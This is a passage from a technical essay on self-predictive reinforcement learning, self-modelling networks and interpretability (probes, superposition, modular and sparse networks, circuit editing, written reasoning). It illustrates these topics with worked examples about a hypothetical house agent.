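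$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(p w x - w x')^2\big] = w^2 (1 - 2\rho p + p^2)$$

The best predictor has $p = \rho$, which leaves a loss of $w^2(1-\rho^2)$. If gradient descent can change $w$ in both places, it can lower this loss by shrinking $w$. With $\rho = 0.9$, halving $w$ from 1 cuts the loss from 0.19 to less than 0.05, although the agent predicts $x'$ no better than before. Training can keep shrinking $w$ until it is zero.

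With a fixed target, gradient descent changes only the $w$ in the prediction, and the gradient is

$$2 p w (p - \rho)$$

This gradient is zero when the predictor is optimal ($p = \rho$), so $w$ does not shrink. If $p$ varies randomly around $\rho$ with variance $s^2$, the gradient averages $2 s^2 w$, and $w$ shrinks again.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version for states made of many numbers. Their proof assumes a linear encoder, a target that the gradient doesn't change, and a predictor that is always optimal for the current encoder. The best linear predictor's errors are uncorrelated with the current state, so the gradient can rotate the encoder's directions but can't shrink or merge them. Two units that start out encoding different things therefore can't become copies of each other. In simulations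 with two units, the units became more alike when the researchers let the gradient change the target or added random noise to the predictor.

### Collapse in practice

The proof doesn't guarantee that a fixed target will protect deep networks, because they aren't linear and their predictors are rarely optimal at every step.

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, tested self-prediction on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. The agents predicted their internal states up to five steps ahead, given the actions they took. The targets came from a second encoder, whose weights $\theta_m$ follow the weights $\theta_o$ of the first:

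$$\theta_m \leftarrow \tau \theta_m + (1-\tau)\theta_o$$

The second encoder changes slowly when $\tau$ is 0.99. When $\tau$ is 0, the two encoders are identical, but the gradient still can't change the target.

The agents' median score was 0.415 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human expert. It fell to 0.278 when the gradient could change the target, below the 0.346 of a comparable agent without self-prediction. When the images were slightly shifted and recoloured during training, $\tau = 0$ worked best, so a slow-moving copy was not essential. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that learning from reward at the same time helps prevent collapse.

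Their loss compares only the directions of the prediction and the target, so shrinking the internal state doesn't lower it. With an ordinary squared difference, the median score was 0.040, barely better than random play. But *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) used a squared loss successfully on simulated robots, so this kind of loss doesn't always cause collapse.

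Ni and colleagues also extended the proof to linear predictors that receive the action, agents that see only part of their surroundings, and slow-moving targets. To look for collapse in deep networks, they measured how many of a state's 50 dimensions were independent across 512 inputs. When the gradient could change the target, the count fell well below 50 and the robots earned less reward, but fixed targets reduced the problem.

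In 20 grid-world tasks that gave a reward only on completion, a slow-moving target preserved the number of dimensions, but a fixed target from the current encoder did not. The theory doesn't explain this difference. An agent trained on reward alone also lost dimensions. Reward may help to prevent collapse, as Schwarzer and colleagues suggest, but it offers little protection when it is rare.

### What the internal state keeps and discards

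If self-prediction succeeds without collapsing, the current internal state $z_t = f(h_t)$ contains everything in the history that helps to predict the next one:

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

A constant state satisfies this too, so the content has to come from somewhere else, usually reward. Suppose the state is also sufficient to work out $Q(z,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Ni and colleagues show that the state then also determines the expected immediate reward:

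$$R(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big]$$

where $z'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The equation subtracts the reward expected from the next state onwards, which leaves the immediate reward, so the agent doesn't need a separate part that learns to predict reward.

In the house, the state has to include the cat's position, because a cat can reduce the agent's reward. It also has to include whether the pantry door is open, because that affects whether the agent can catch a mouse later. It can leave out the picture on a television, even if the television fills half the agent's view. An agent trained to predict its next view would have to include the picture, because it is part of that view.

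Ni and colleagues tested this by adding between 16 and 256 random numbers to the robots' observations. Agents that predicted their next observation got worse much faster than agents that predicted their next internal state. To the researchers' surprise, agents trained on reward alone did worse than both, although they didn't have to predict the random numbers. Every method did badly on a four-legged robot with 128 random inputs. In the grid worlds, which had no such noise, predicting observations worked better than predicting internal states.

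Without reward, whether the agent's state keeps a feature of the situation depends on how predictable that feature is. In Tang and colleagues' model, some features have an expected next value of $\lambda$ times their current value. A feature with $\lambda = 0.9$ changes slowly, one with $\lambda = -0.8$ tends to reverse at each step, and one with $\lambda = 0$ is unpredictable. If the agent is as likely to move from one situation to another as to move back, training tends to increase the sum of $\lambda^2$ over the features that the state keeps. If the state has room for only two of three features, with $\lambda$ values of 0.9, $-0.8$ and 0.3, the best choice is the first two, for a total of 1.45, but training may get stuck on a worse choice.

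This sum does not account for usefulness. A house agent that learned only this way might track the slow change in daylight and ignore a mouse that darts at random.

### Predicting with and without the action

Tang and colleagues' predictor doesn't receive the agent's action, while the predictors in the Atari and robot experiments do. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how this changes what an agent learns. Let $T_a(y \mid x)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from situation $x$ to situation $y$. A predictor that doesn't receive the action can learn only the average over the agent's own choices:

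$$T^\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, T_a(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the house agent is in either the kitchen or the pantry, and at each step it stays put or goes through the door, with equal probability. Let $s$ be 1 in the kitchen and $-1$ in the pantry. Staying multiplies $s$ by 1, and going through the door multiplies it by $-1$. These multipliers average to 0, so without the action, the agent's current location doesn't help predict its next one, and training doesn't favor keeping the current location in the representation. Given the action, the current location predicts the next one perfectly.

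Khetarpal and colleagues express the difference in terms of $\lambda_a$, the multiplier for action $a$. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the agent chooses every action equally often,

$$\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_a(\lambda_a)$$

The left-hand side measures how strongly training favours a feature when the predictor receives the action, and the squared average on the right measures the same thing when the predictor doesn't receive it. For the agent's location, the equation reads $1 = 0 + 1$. The variance is large for features that different actions affect differently, which is presumably why predicting with the action gave better results overall in grid worlds and simple control tasks.

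A predictor that receives the action as input has to learn how the world responds to it, but does not have to learn which actions the agent is likely to take. So although researchers call the agent's representation self-predictive, a low value of the loss at the start of this section is not in itself evidence that the agent can predict its own behaviour.

A model $T^\pi$ that predicts the next state without taking the action as input reflects the agent's habits, but mixes them with the behaviour of the world. Suppose that the pantry door is closed 90% of the time just after the agent goes through it. The agent might close it nine times out of ten, or it might never touch the door and a draught might close it that often. $T^\pi$ is the same in both cases. An agent that has learned only this average can predict a world that includes the agent itself, without representing which part of the prediction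 depends on its own behaviour. With separate models of its habit and the draught, it could work out what would happen if it decided to leave the door open.

### The donut argument

In 2022, the critic gave the example of someone who plans to leave a grocery shop but passes the donuts and stops to stare. The critic thought an agent trained to predict its future observations, together with some of its recurrent state, would presumably learn to expect this.

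The argument first requires the agent to learn from a prediction loss. Ruthenis's toy agent need not have one, because the outside process adjusts it only for reward. Some real agents have one, but it may not train them to predict their own behaviour. For example, Kobayashi and colleagues trained networks to predict an expert's next observations.

The agent's future observations also have to depend on what it does. They do in the shop, because someone who stops will see donuts for the next minute. For an observation $k$ steps ahead,

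$$P(o_{t+k} \mid h_t) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} P(\mathbf{a} \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+k} \mid h_t, \mathbf{a})$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the sequence of actions up to that point. To predict well, the agent needs $P(\mathbf{a} \mid h_t)$, a forecast of its own actions. If the loss supplies the actions, as in the Atari experiments, this need disappears.

The next step is that the actions depend on which heuristics fire, so the agent's plan is not enough to predict them. Suppose the shopper stops on 80% of visits. A predictor that trusts the plan might give stopping a probability of only 5%. Its average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is

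$$-0.8 \ln 0.05 - 0.2 \ln 0.95 \approx 2.41$$

A predictor that accounts for the habit and gives stopping a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.50. Learning the habit therefore lowers the loss. But if the agent passes donuts only once in a thousand predictions, the reduction averages 0.002 per prediction, and training may reduce other errors first.

Predicting the recurrent state could make the connection more direct. If the predicted part of that state includes the donut heuristic's activation, the agent has to predict whether the heuristic will fire, even when it is given the current action. For example, given a step towards the exit, it would have to predict whether that step will set off the heuristic. But if the agent learns the encoder that produces the targets, it may learn to leave out activations that are hard to predict, which could include the heuristic's.

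The critic's conclusion is therefore plausible for agents that predict far enough ahead without knowing their actions, or that predict the part of their state in which heuristics show up, but it doesn't follow for every agent with a self-predictive loss.

Ruthenis replied that this would not make the heuristics legible. In his view, a separate process in the agent would model the heuristics from their externally observed behaviour. A shop assistant who has often seen the same customer stop at the donuts can predict the next stop without knowing whether the cause is hunger, the smell or the coloured icing.

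The reply works well for predictions of observations but is less complete for predictions of the recurrent state, because the agent then learns from its internal activations as well as its outward behaviour. Even then, accurately predicting that the donut heuristic's activation will be 8 doesn't show how the heuristic computes that value.

An agent could also predict what a heuristic will do by running it on an imagined situation. The house agent might run its cat heuristic on an imagined cat and note which movement it outputs. Ruthenis describes people doing something similar when they vividly imagine a scene, which can trigger the same reactions as the real scene and so improve their predictions, even though they don't know why they react that way. This would be another case of reuse, since the agent wouldn't need a second copy of the heuristic to make the prediction.

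A forecast of an action is different from a plan. The Sokoban agents' internal routes are plans, since editing them redirected the agents. The agents learned these routes from reward, without a loss for predicting their own future. In the shop example, the shopper plans to leave but forecasts that they will stop. If an experimenter changes the forecast to walking past and the shopper still stops, the forecast wasn't controlling the action. It could still affect behaviour indirectly, for instance if a planner used it to choose a different aisle.

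### Decoding future positions in ForageWorld

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used a simulated environment called ForageWorld to look for information about an agent's future. The agent must find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators in a 96×96 arena, but it sees only a 9×11 window of it. The layout changes every episode. After exploring a new arena, trained agents returned to places where they had found food, often by direct routes.

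The agents had a recurrent state of 512 numbers. Linear decoders could use the state at one moment to estimate the agent's position up to 50–100 steps earlier or later more accurately than chance. The researchers trained the decoders on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the rest. They interpret the results as evidence of memory and planning in agents with no explicit world-model.

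But reward was not the agents' only source of training. They also had an extra output that had to give their current position relative to where they started:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the true position and $\hat p_t$ is the agent's estimate. The task is to estimate the agent's current position, so it didn't directly train the agents to predict their future. But when agents were trained without this task, the decoders' accuracy for both past and future positions fell to chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. The reward objective alone therefore wasn't enough to produce the positional information that the decoders found.

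An agent's current position also helps predict its future positions, even if the agent has no plan. The researchers compared the decoders' errors with the agent's average displacement, which is roughly the error from guessing that the agent will stay where it is. If one coordinate has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ with its value some steps later, guessing that the agent won't move gives an average squared error of $2(1-\rho)$, while the best linear guess from the current position gives $1-\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the errors are 1 and 0.75. The linear guess does better because an agent near the edge of the arena is more likely to move back towards the middle than to go further out. A decoder could therefore beat the displacement baseline even if the agent had no planned destination.

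Decoding past and future positions relied on partly different units, especially over longer intervals, so the state probably contains more than the current position. But the difference could come from the agent's direction of travel. An agent heading east was probably further west a moment ago and will probably be further east soon, whether or not it has chosen a destination. A stronger test would compare the decoders with a predictor given the agent's position and recent movements. It would also overwrite the decoded future position to see whether the agent then goes somewhere else.

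The ForageWorld results are weaker evidence than the Sokoban experiments that an agent represents its own future actions. But they show that training an agent to track one fact about itself can make other facts about its past and future readable.

### Networks that predict their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, made networks predict their own activations and examined what happened to the networks. They used classifiers for handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews, not agents. Besides assigning a class, each network had to output an estimate $\hat a$ of the activations $a$ in one or more of its own layers:

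$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n} \lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss, $n$ is the number of activations, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of the two tasks. The networks estimated activations from the same pass through the network, so they didn't have to predict the future.

The researchers deliberately let the target change, so a network could improve either by predicting its activations better or by making them easier to predict. They expected it to do some of each, and to become simpler as a result.

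After removing the extra outputs, the researchers measured each network's simplicity in two ways. They measured the spread of the weights in the last layer, which is narrower when more weights are close to zero. They also estimated the real log canonical threshold, a measure of the network's effective number of dimensions that is lower for simpler networks. Both measures generally fell when networks had to predict themselves, and the threshold usually fell further as $w_s$ increased. Accuracy stayed about the same or dropped slightly, except on the film reviews, where it rose a little. The threshold is hard to estimate, and the researchers chose the settings for estimating it partly by judging the shape of the resulting loss curves.

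This simplification may have the same cause as collapse. A network could predict its own activations perfectly by making them constant, and only the classification task prevents this. The largest values of $w_s$ stopped the two smallest sizes of digit network from learning to classify digits properly. But shrinking the activations alone wouldn't explain the narrower spread of weights, because the last layer would then need larger weights to produce the same class scores.

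The networks may not have learned much about themselves. In the digit networks, the last layer receives the hidden activations it has to estimate, so it could in principle predict them perfectly by copying them, without any information about what they do.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) proposes a harder task, in which a network learns to predict how changes to its internal structure will affect its behavior. For the house agent, this could mean predicting that it would chase a mouse past the cat if someone removed its cat detector. The agent couldn't make this prediction by copying the detector's current activation, because the outcome depends on how the detector affects the rest of the network.

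Premakumar and colleagues suggest that networks that learn to predict themselves should also be easier for others to predict, which might help agents cooperate. A simpler network may well be easier to predict, but they measured the networks' weights and effective dimensions and did not test how well another network or a person could predict a network's behaviour.

### Accurate reports about oneself

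An agent can report accurately on itself without special access to its internal state. Suppose the house agent learns to switch on a light when it is about to flee, and this signal is accurate 95% of the time. If an onlooker who sees only the cat's position can predict fleeing 94% of the time, the agent may just be relying on the cat's position too. A test of special access therefore needs such an onlooker as a control, with as much experience of the agent's behaviour as the agent had when it learned to use the light.

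Changing the agent's internal state without changing its surroundings is a better test. The experimenter could activate cat-avoidance when there is no cat in the house. If the light comes on, it depends on the internal state and not just on the presence of a cat. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test on a language model. They planted a concept in its activations, and the model had to name the concept without being able to infer it from the text.

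Such experiments need controls. A model that always claims to notice a planted thought would be right whenever the experimenter plants one, so the experimenter should plant nothing in some trials. Planting "cat" might also make the model more likely to answer "cat" to any question, so the experimenter should ask unrelated questions too and check that the model doesn't answer "cat" to those.

The extra output in ForageWorld is a trained self-report of the agent's location only. An agent could give its position to the nearest square without being able to report where it is going or why.

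Further training can also show what a report depends on. Suppose the house agent learns not to flee from cats, while the part of the network that controls the light stays the same. If the light responds to the cat's distance, it will keep signalling an escape when a cat comes near, even though the agent no longer flees. If it responds to the activation of cat-avoidance, it should stay off once a nearby cat no longer raises that activation.

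## What sharing and modularity do to the readability of decisions

An agent can report only what it has an output for, so anyone who wants to know more has to examine its internals. How much work this takes depends on whether its sub-policies share components and whether they represent information in a common format.

Suppose the house agent has five sub-policies, for chasing mice, fleeing from cats, looking for food, hiding and exploring. Each one receives positions from the world-model and sends out a direction and an activation strength, so there are three kinds of message. Each also needs a trigger to compute the strength from the scene and a route-finder to compute the direction.

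If five sub-policies each encode three kinds of message in a private format, an observer needs 15 decoders, compared with three if the formats are common. If each sub-policy also has its own trigger and route-finder, there are ten mechanisms to understand. Sharing one route-finder reduces that to six, because the five triggers have to respond to different things and must stay separate.

| | Private formats | Common formats |
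|---|---|---|
| Separate machinery | Messages: readable with 15 decoders. Mechanism: 10 parts, each a fresh problem. Goal: the observer infers it from behaviour, once per sub-policy. | Messages: readable with 3 decoders. Mechanism: still 10 parts. Goal: the observer still infers it from behaviour. |
| Shared machinery | Messages: readable with 15 decoders. Mechanism: 6 parts, plus whatever lets the route-finder accept five codes. Goal: the current destination is readable, in five codes. | Messages: readable with 3 decoders. Mechanism: 6 parts. Goal: the current destination is readable with one decoder, but not the reason for it. |

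Ruthenis expected something like the top-right cell, at least for the messages that heuristics post to the common channel, while his critic's claims suggest the bottom-right cell. The bottom-left cell is probably uncommon, because parts that send messages to the same receiver tend to adopt one code. It could still occur if the route-finder also receives a signal indicating which sub-policy is active.

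Common formats save more work as the agent grows. With 50 sub-policies, they reduce the number of decoders from 150 to 3, while a shared route-finder only reduces the number of mechanisms from 100 to 51. Sharing mechanisms would help more in an agent that did most of its computation in a planner and had very simple triggers.

### What one decoded format gives

The right-hand column suggests that decoding the common format once might make the agent's decisions readable, though the observer would first have to establish that the sub-policies share that format. If the observer trains three probes on mouse-chasing, trying each one on the other four sub-policies takes 12 tests.

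If the probes pass, the observer can predict the agent's next step from the strengths on the common channel, such as 400 for mouse-chasing and 8 for fleeing.

But the messages don't show what would happen if the cat walked in. The strength of fleeing might jump to 500, or it might never rise above 300, in which case the agent would run past the cat. Which happens depends on the trigger for fleeing, so the observer has to study the trigger or wait for a cat. The problem is worse for a sub-policy that hasn't fired yet, because someone could read every message for a month without finding any sign of it.

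Some decisions may also bypass the shared format. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a language model's shared format, the model named French authors but kept writing in Spanish. The argument therefore works for predicting the next few actions if the decision passes through the decoded channel, but not for predicting behaviour in new situations, which depends on the mechanism.

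### Unused information, crowded units and hidden aims

Even the claim about messages faces the objection that a probe can read information the network doesn't use. Suppose the later layers respond to the activations $h$ only through $r \cdot h$, while a probe reads $w \cdot h$. Adding a little of the probe's direction to the activations changes what the later layers receive by

$$\Delta = r \cdot (h + \varepsilon w) - r \cdot h = \varepsilon\, r \cdot w$$

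If $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, the change is zero. The second unit may track the cat's distance perfectly, but the agent would behave the same way if it didn't.

The best way to check a probe's reading is a causal intervention, in which the experimenter edits the information the probe found and sees whether the agent's behaviour changes. This takes less work when the sub-policies share a common format, because the experimenter can write the same edit into all five. But if the agent has a second copy of the information elsewhere, the edit may not change its behaviour even though it uses the information.

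Another objection is that one unit can carry several features. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. For example, two units could represent a cat, a mouse and an open door with three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0), \quad d_{\text{mouse}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_{\text{door}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

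When there is only a cat, the probe along the cat direction outputs 1 and the mouse and door probes each output −½. When there are a cat and a mouse, the three outputs are ½, ½ and −1. A threshold of ¼ gives the right answer in both cases. But if all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), which is also the code for an empty room with a closed door, so the arrangement works only if the three rarely occur together. It also makes individual units misleading, because silencing the first unit erases the cat and weakens the signals for the mouse and the door.

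An observer can look for directions instead of units, since the features for cats, mice and doors each have their own direction. This is easy with labelled examples of all three, but much harder for someone who doesn't know which features to look for. Researchers have therefore also tried to train networks with less superposition.

The objection about aims remains even if the decoding is perfect. Suppose the observer correctly decodes the route-finder's destination as the pantry. The agent may be going there for a mouse, food or a hiding place. The observer can test this by moving these things and seeing which one the destination follows. If the mouse moves to the hall and the destination moves with it, food is not the explanation. Decoding the destination makes the test quicker, because the observer doesn't have to wait for the agent to arrive. But the test can only distinguish aims that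 someone has thought of, and only in situations where they call for different destinations.

### Policies built from readable parts

Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025), in *SMOSE*, warn that explaining an opaque agent after training can convince observers that it acts for the right reasons when it doesn't. Their alternative is a controller for simulated robots that people can read in full. It has eight sub-policies, each of which multiplies the robot's observations $s$ by a table of weights $\theta_m$ to set the forces at the joints. A router with its own table $\Theta$ gives every sub-policy a score, and the one with the highest score takes control for that step:

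$$m^* = \arg\max_m\, (\Theta s)_m, \qquad a = \theta_{m^*} s$$

Reinforcement learning trains the router and the sub-policies together. In the table, this design falls under separate machinery with common formats, because every sub-policy takes the same physical quantities as input and sets the same forces.

In one task, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. Say the target's vertical coordinate $y_T$ is 0.1, and the fingertip is 0.1 to the right of the target and 0.1 below it, so that $\Delta x = 0.1$ and $\Delta y = -0.1$. Leaving out small weights, the score of the fourth sub-policy is

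$$4.1\,y_T + 2.1\,\Delta x - 6.0\,\Delta y = 0.41 + 0.21 + 0.60 = 1.22$$

The next highest score is 0.97, so the fourth sub-policy takes over. It sets the force at the first joint to about $-3.9$ times the target's horizontal coordinate and the force at the second to $2.9\,\Delta y$, so a reader can check the whole decision with a calculator.

Yet Vincze and colleagues find that this sub-policy tends to move the arm away from the target. They suggest that another sub-policy with a similar tendency probably builds up momentum for later steps. They have to guess at its purpose even though they can see every weight, because the purpose of one sub-policy depends on how all eight take turns over many steps.

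The SMOSE paper tested ten trained controllers per task for 100 episodes each. Its table compares their average reward with that of two neural policies, one with about as many total parameters as SMOSE and one with about 70,000 or more.

| Task | SMOSE | Neural policy of similar size | Large neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,224 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
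| Cheetah | 7,310 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Reacher (the arm) | −5.49 | −4.02 | −3.75 |
| Swimmer | 45.4 | 71.9 | 68.6 |

The performance lost to readability varies widely by task. SMOSE nearly matched the large network on Walker and slightly beat it on Hopper, but scored 38% lower on Cheetah. Its controllers also aren't always quick to read, since the one for Ant has 3,808 parameters, compared with 480 for the arm.

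Wabartha and Pineau's *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (2024) presents a different compromise, the HyperCombinator, which also has linear sub-policies but uses an ordinary neural network to choose among them. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, a version with 8 sub-policies scored 0.81, a version with 64 scored 0.85, and a normal neural policy scored 0.87. Many normal neural policies are also made of linear pieces, but they have far too many pieces to read. Even a small one that Wabartha and Pineau examined used about 950 different pieces in 1,000 steps.

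A person can follow the sequence of sub-policies because there are only eight. In one maze, a four-legged robot alternated between two sub-policies to walk straight and between two others to turn. The HyperCombinator policies lost more performance in mazes than in simple control tasks, needing more training than the normal policy and failing more often. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that their design doesn't fully explain why the agent took an action, because the network that chooses the sub-policies is opaque. In the house agent, this would be like having five readable route-finders and five unreadable triggers, so an observer could see how the agent was fleeing but couldn't tell what would make it flee.

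### Training networks to be modular or sparse

One argument against common formats is that separate modules are easier to understand, because an observer can study one and ignore the rest. If the house agent's five sub-policies are isolated, an observer only has to understand those five, but if every pair interacts, there are also ten interactions to understand. The argument depends on each isolated module doing a recognisable job, and researchers have tested whether this happens by training networks to be modular.

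Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the units on either side of a layer's weights into groups and measured how much of the squared weight lies within groups:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}$$

In an ordinary image classifier with two groups, $C$ was about 0.6, when chance would give 0.5. Training networks to increase $C$ along with accuracy, usually with four groups, was effective at separating the wiring. A small transformer could learn a modular arithmetic task with its groups completely separated.

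Modular training did not make the groups more specialised, however. When Golechha and colleagues switched off groups in a modular image classifier, they found one that was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in an ordinary classifier specialised in the same way. In the language model Gemma, trained on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised by topic with or without modular training, and the modular version performed worse. The researchers conclude that the modules didn't bring the interpretability benefits they had expected, possibly because they had divided the network at the wrong scale.

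Modular training made circuits smaller. In the ordinary image classifier, the circuit for a class had 61% more parameters on average than in the modular one. Connections between groups made up less than 0.4% of the network, so removing them can't alone explain the difference.

Isolation also leaves less room for superposition. Golechha and colleagues use a bound under which a layer of $n$ units has room for about $e^{\varepsilon^2 n/8}$ directions that are orthogonal to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. At a tolerance of 0.5, a layer of 1,000 units has room for about 37 trillion directions, while four isolated groups of 250 units have room for about 2,500 each, or 10,000 in all. An observer then has far fewer directions to search, but the network can also represent less.

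Agents that learn from reward have given somewhat better results. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small agents to reach goals on grids. They gave every neuron a position and penalised connections according to both strength and length, roughly as

$$L_{\text{cc}} = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\big(d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two neurons. At a distance of 1, two connections of strength 1 cost 1.39 between them, while a single connection of strength 2 costs 1.10, so the penalty favours a few strong connections. During training, the researchers also moved neurons to positions that made their connections cheaper.

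The networks developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement, and a third module when the grid had a third dimension. Soligo and colleagues confirmed what each module did by editing its weights. The modules were divided by direction rather than by goal. Each handled obstacles along its own axis, so no single module was responsible for avoiding them. When the agent had to go to one of two keys, both modules still shared the information about which key was the target, however strong the penalty.

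The agents succeeded moderately less often as the penalty increased. With moving obstacles, a strong penalty made the modules fully independent, but the networks also began giving more weight to the goal than to the obstacles. If the same happened in the house agent, training it to be readable could make it less careful about cats.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code without imposing any groups. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

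They measured the effect on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the models did depend on these circuits.

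One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the model has to close the quote.

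Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. An observer who had learned to read "nesting depth" from the activations, without understanding how the circuit computes it, would have had little reason to expect this failure.

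Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they haven't been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting one circuit by hand took about a day, even though they chose circuits that looked simple. Some superposition also remained, especially in harder tasks.

Researchers have tried to get around this drawback by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This result is preliminary and comes from very simple tasks, and none of these models is an agent with competing sub-policies.

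Sparsity doesn't eliminate sharing either. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights have understandable roles, which isn't true in dense models, but that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Having few connections seems to help an observer more than having separate groups. Golechha and colleagues produced modules that were isolated but not meaningful, while Gao and colleagues' circuits were understandable mostly because they were small.

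### Editing shared parts and duplicates

Someone who wants to stop the house agent from chasing mice might disable its route-finder. If the sub-policies share the route-finder, the agent can no longer escape from cats either. Editing something that only mouse-chasing uses, such as its trigger, would be safer. Sharing helps with repairs, though, because correcting one error in the route-finder improves all five sub-policies.

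Language models seem to use many of the same large components for different tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. The circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that contain its nonlinear neurons. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. Such overlap makes it harder to edit one task without harming others.

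With the first method, the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, by the measure de Varda and colleagues used for arithmetic. Two randomly chosen tenths of a model would overlap by about 0.05. Most of the shared components were MLP blocks, which contain thousands of neurons each, so two tasks could use the same block but different neurons within it.

Li and Subramani therefore repeated the analysis with individual neurons. Removing a task's neurons damaged that task far more than others. But the model used largely different neurons from one example of a task to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 89% for components. Removing whole components to edit one task will therefore damage unrelated tasks, while removing only the recurring neurons will leave most of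 what the model uses on a given example in place.

The measured overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than the overlap between the first method's circuits for different tasks. Some of the apparent sharing may therefore come from which components a method tends to pick out.

Some parts of a network are probably safer to edit than others. In GPT-2 Small, *Beyond Patching* (2026) identifies units that all 12 of its test tasks depend on, while the more specialised units are mostly attention heads in the later layers. An edit to those heads should have fewer side effects but, as with the subgoal controllers, it may come too late to change the decision.

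Duplicates cause the opposite problem. Suppose the house agent has two cat detectors, $c_1$ and $c_2$, each of which outputs 1 when a cat is in view, and it flees whenever

$$c_1 + c_2 > 0.5$$

If an agent has two detectors that can each make it flee, removing either one changes nothing, because the other is enough. An experimenter who tests one part at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both would stop the agent from fleeing. Testing pairs would reveal this, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of parts. A model with 384 attention heads has 73,536 pairs, and if there are three copies of the detector, testing pairs would miss them too.

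Duplicates can also belong to different sub-policies. If each of the five has its own record of the pantry door, changing the mouse-chasing record to "closed" makes the agent avoid the door when it chases a mouse. The agent will still run through the door to escape from a cat, and the edit has no visible effect while it explores. To check an edit, an experimenter therefore has to test every sub-policy that might hold its own copy. This matters most when the aim is to remove something dangerous, because a test that activates only the edited copy will make the removal look complete.

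### Reasoning written in words

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. This text is an interface, because each word the model produces becomes input for the words that follow, and it is also a common format that people can read without a decoder. If the house agent wrote "The cat is asleep, so I can cross the kitchen to reach the mouse", an observer would learn which facts it had considered and what it planned to do.

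A transformer's late layers can't pass a result back to its early ones within a single pass, but writing a word lets them do so. A long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last may therefore have to go through the text, which is a reason to expect some of a model's important steps to appear there. A short calculation doesn't have to go through the text, and the model that worked out how many legs a spider has did so without writing "spider".

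The objections to decoded activations also apply to the agent's written reasoning. The agent may not use what it writes, which an experimenter can test by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes to match. If the agent writes that the cat is awake but crosses the kitchen anyway, that sentence probably wasn't guiding the decision.

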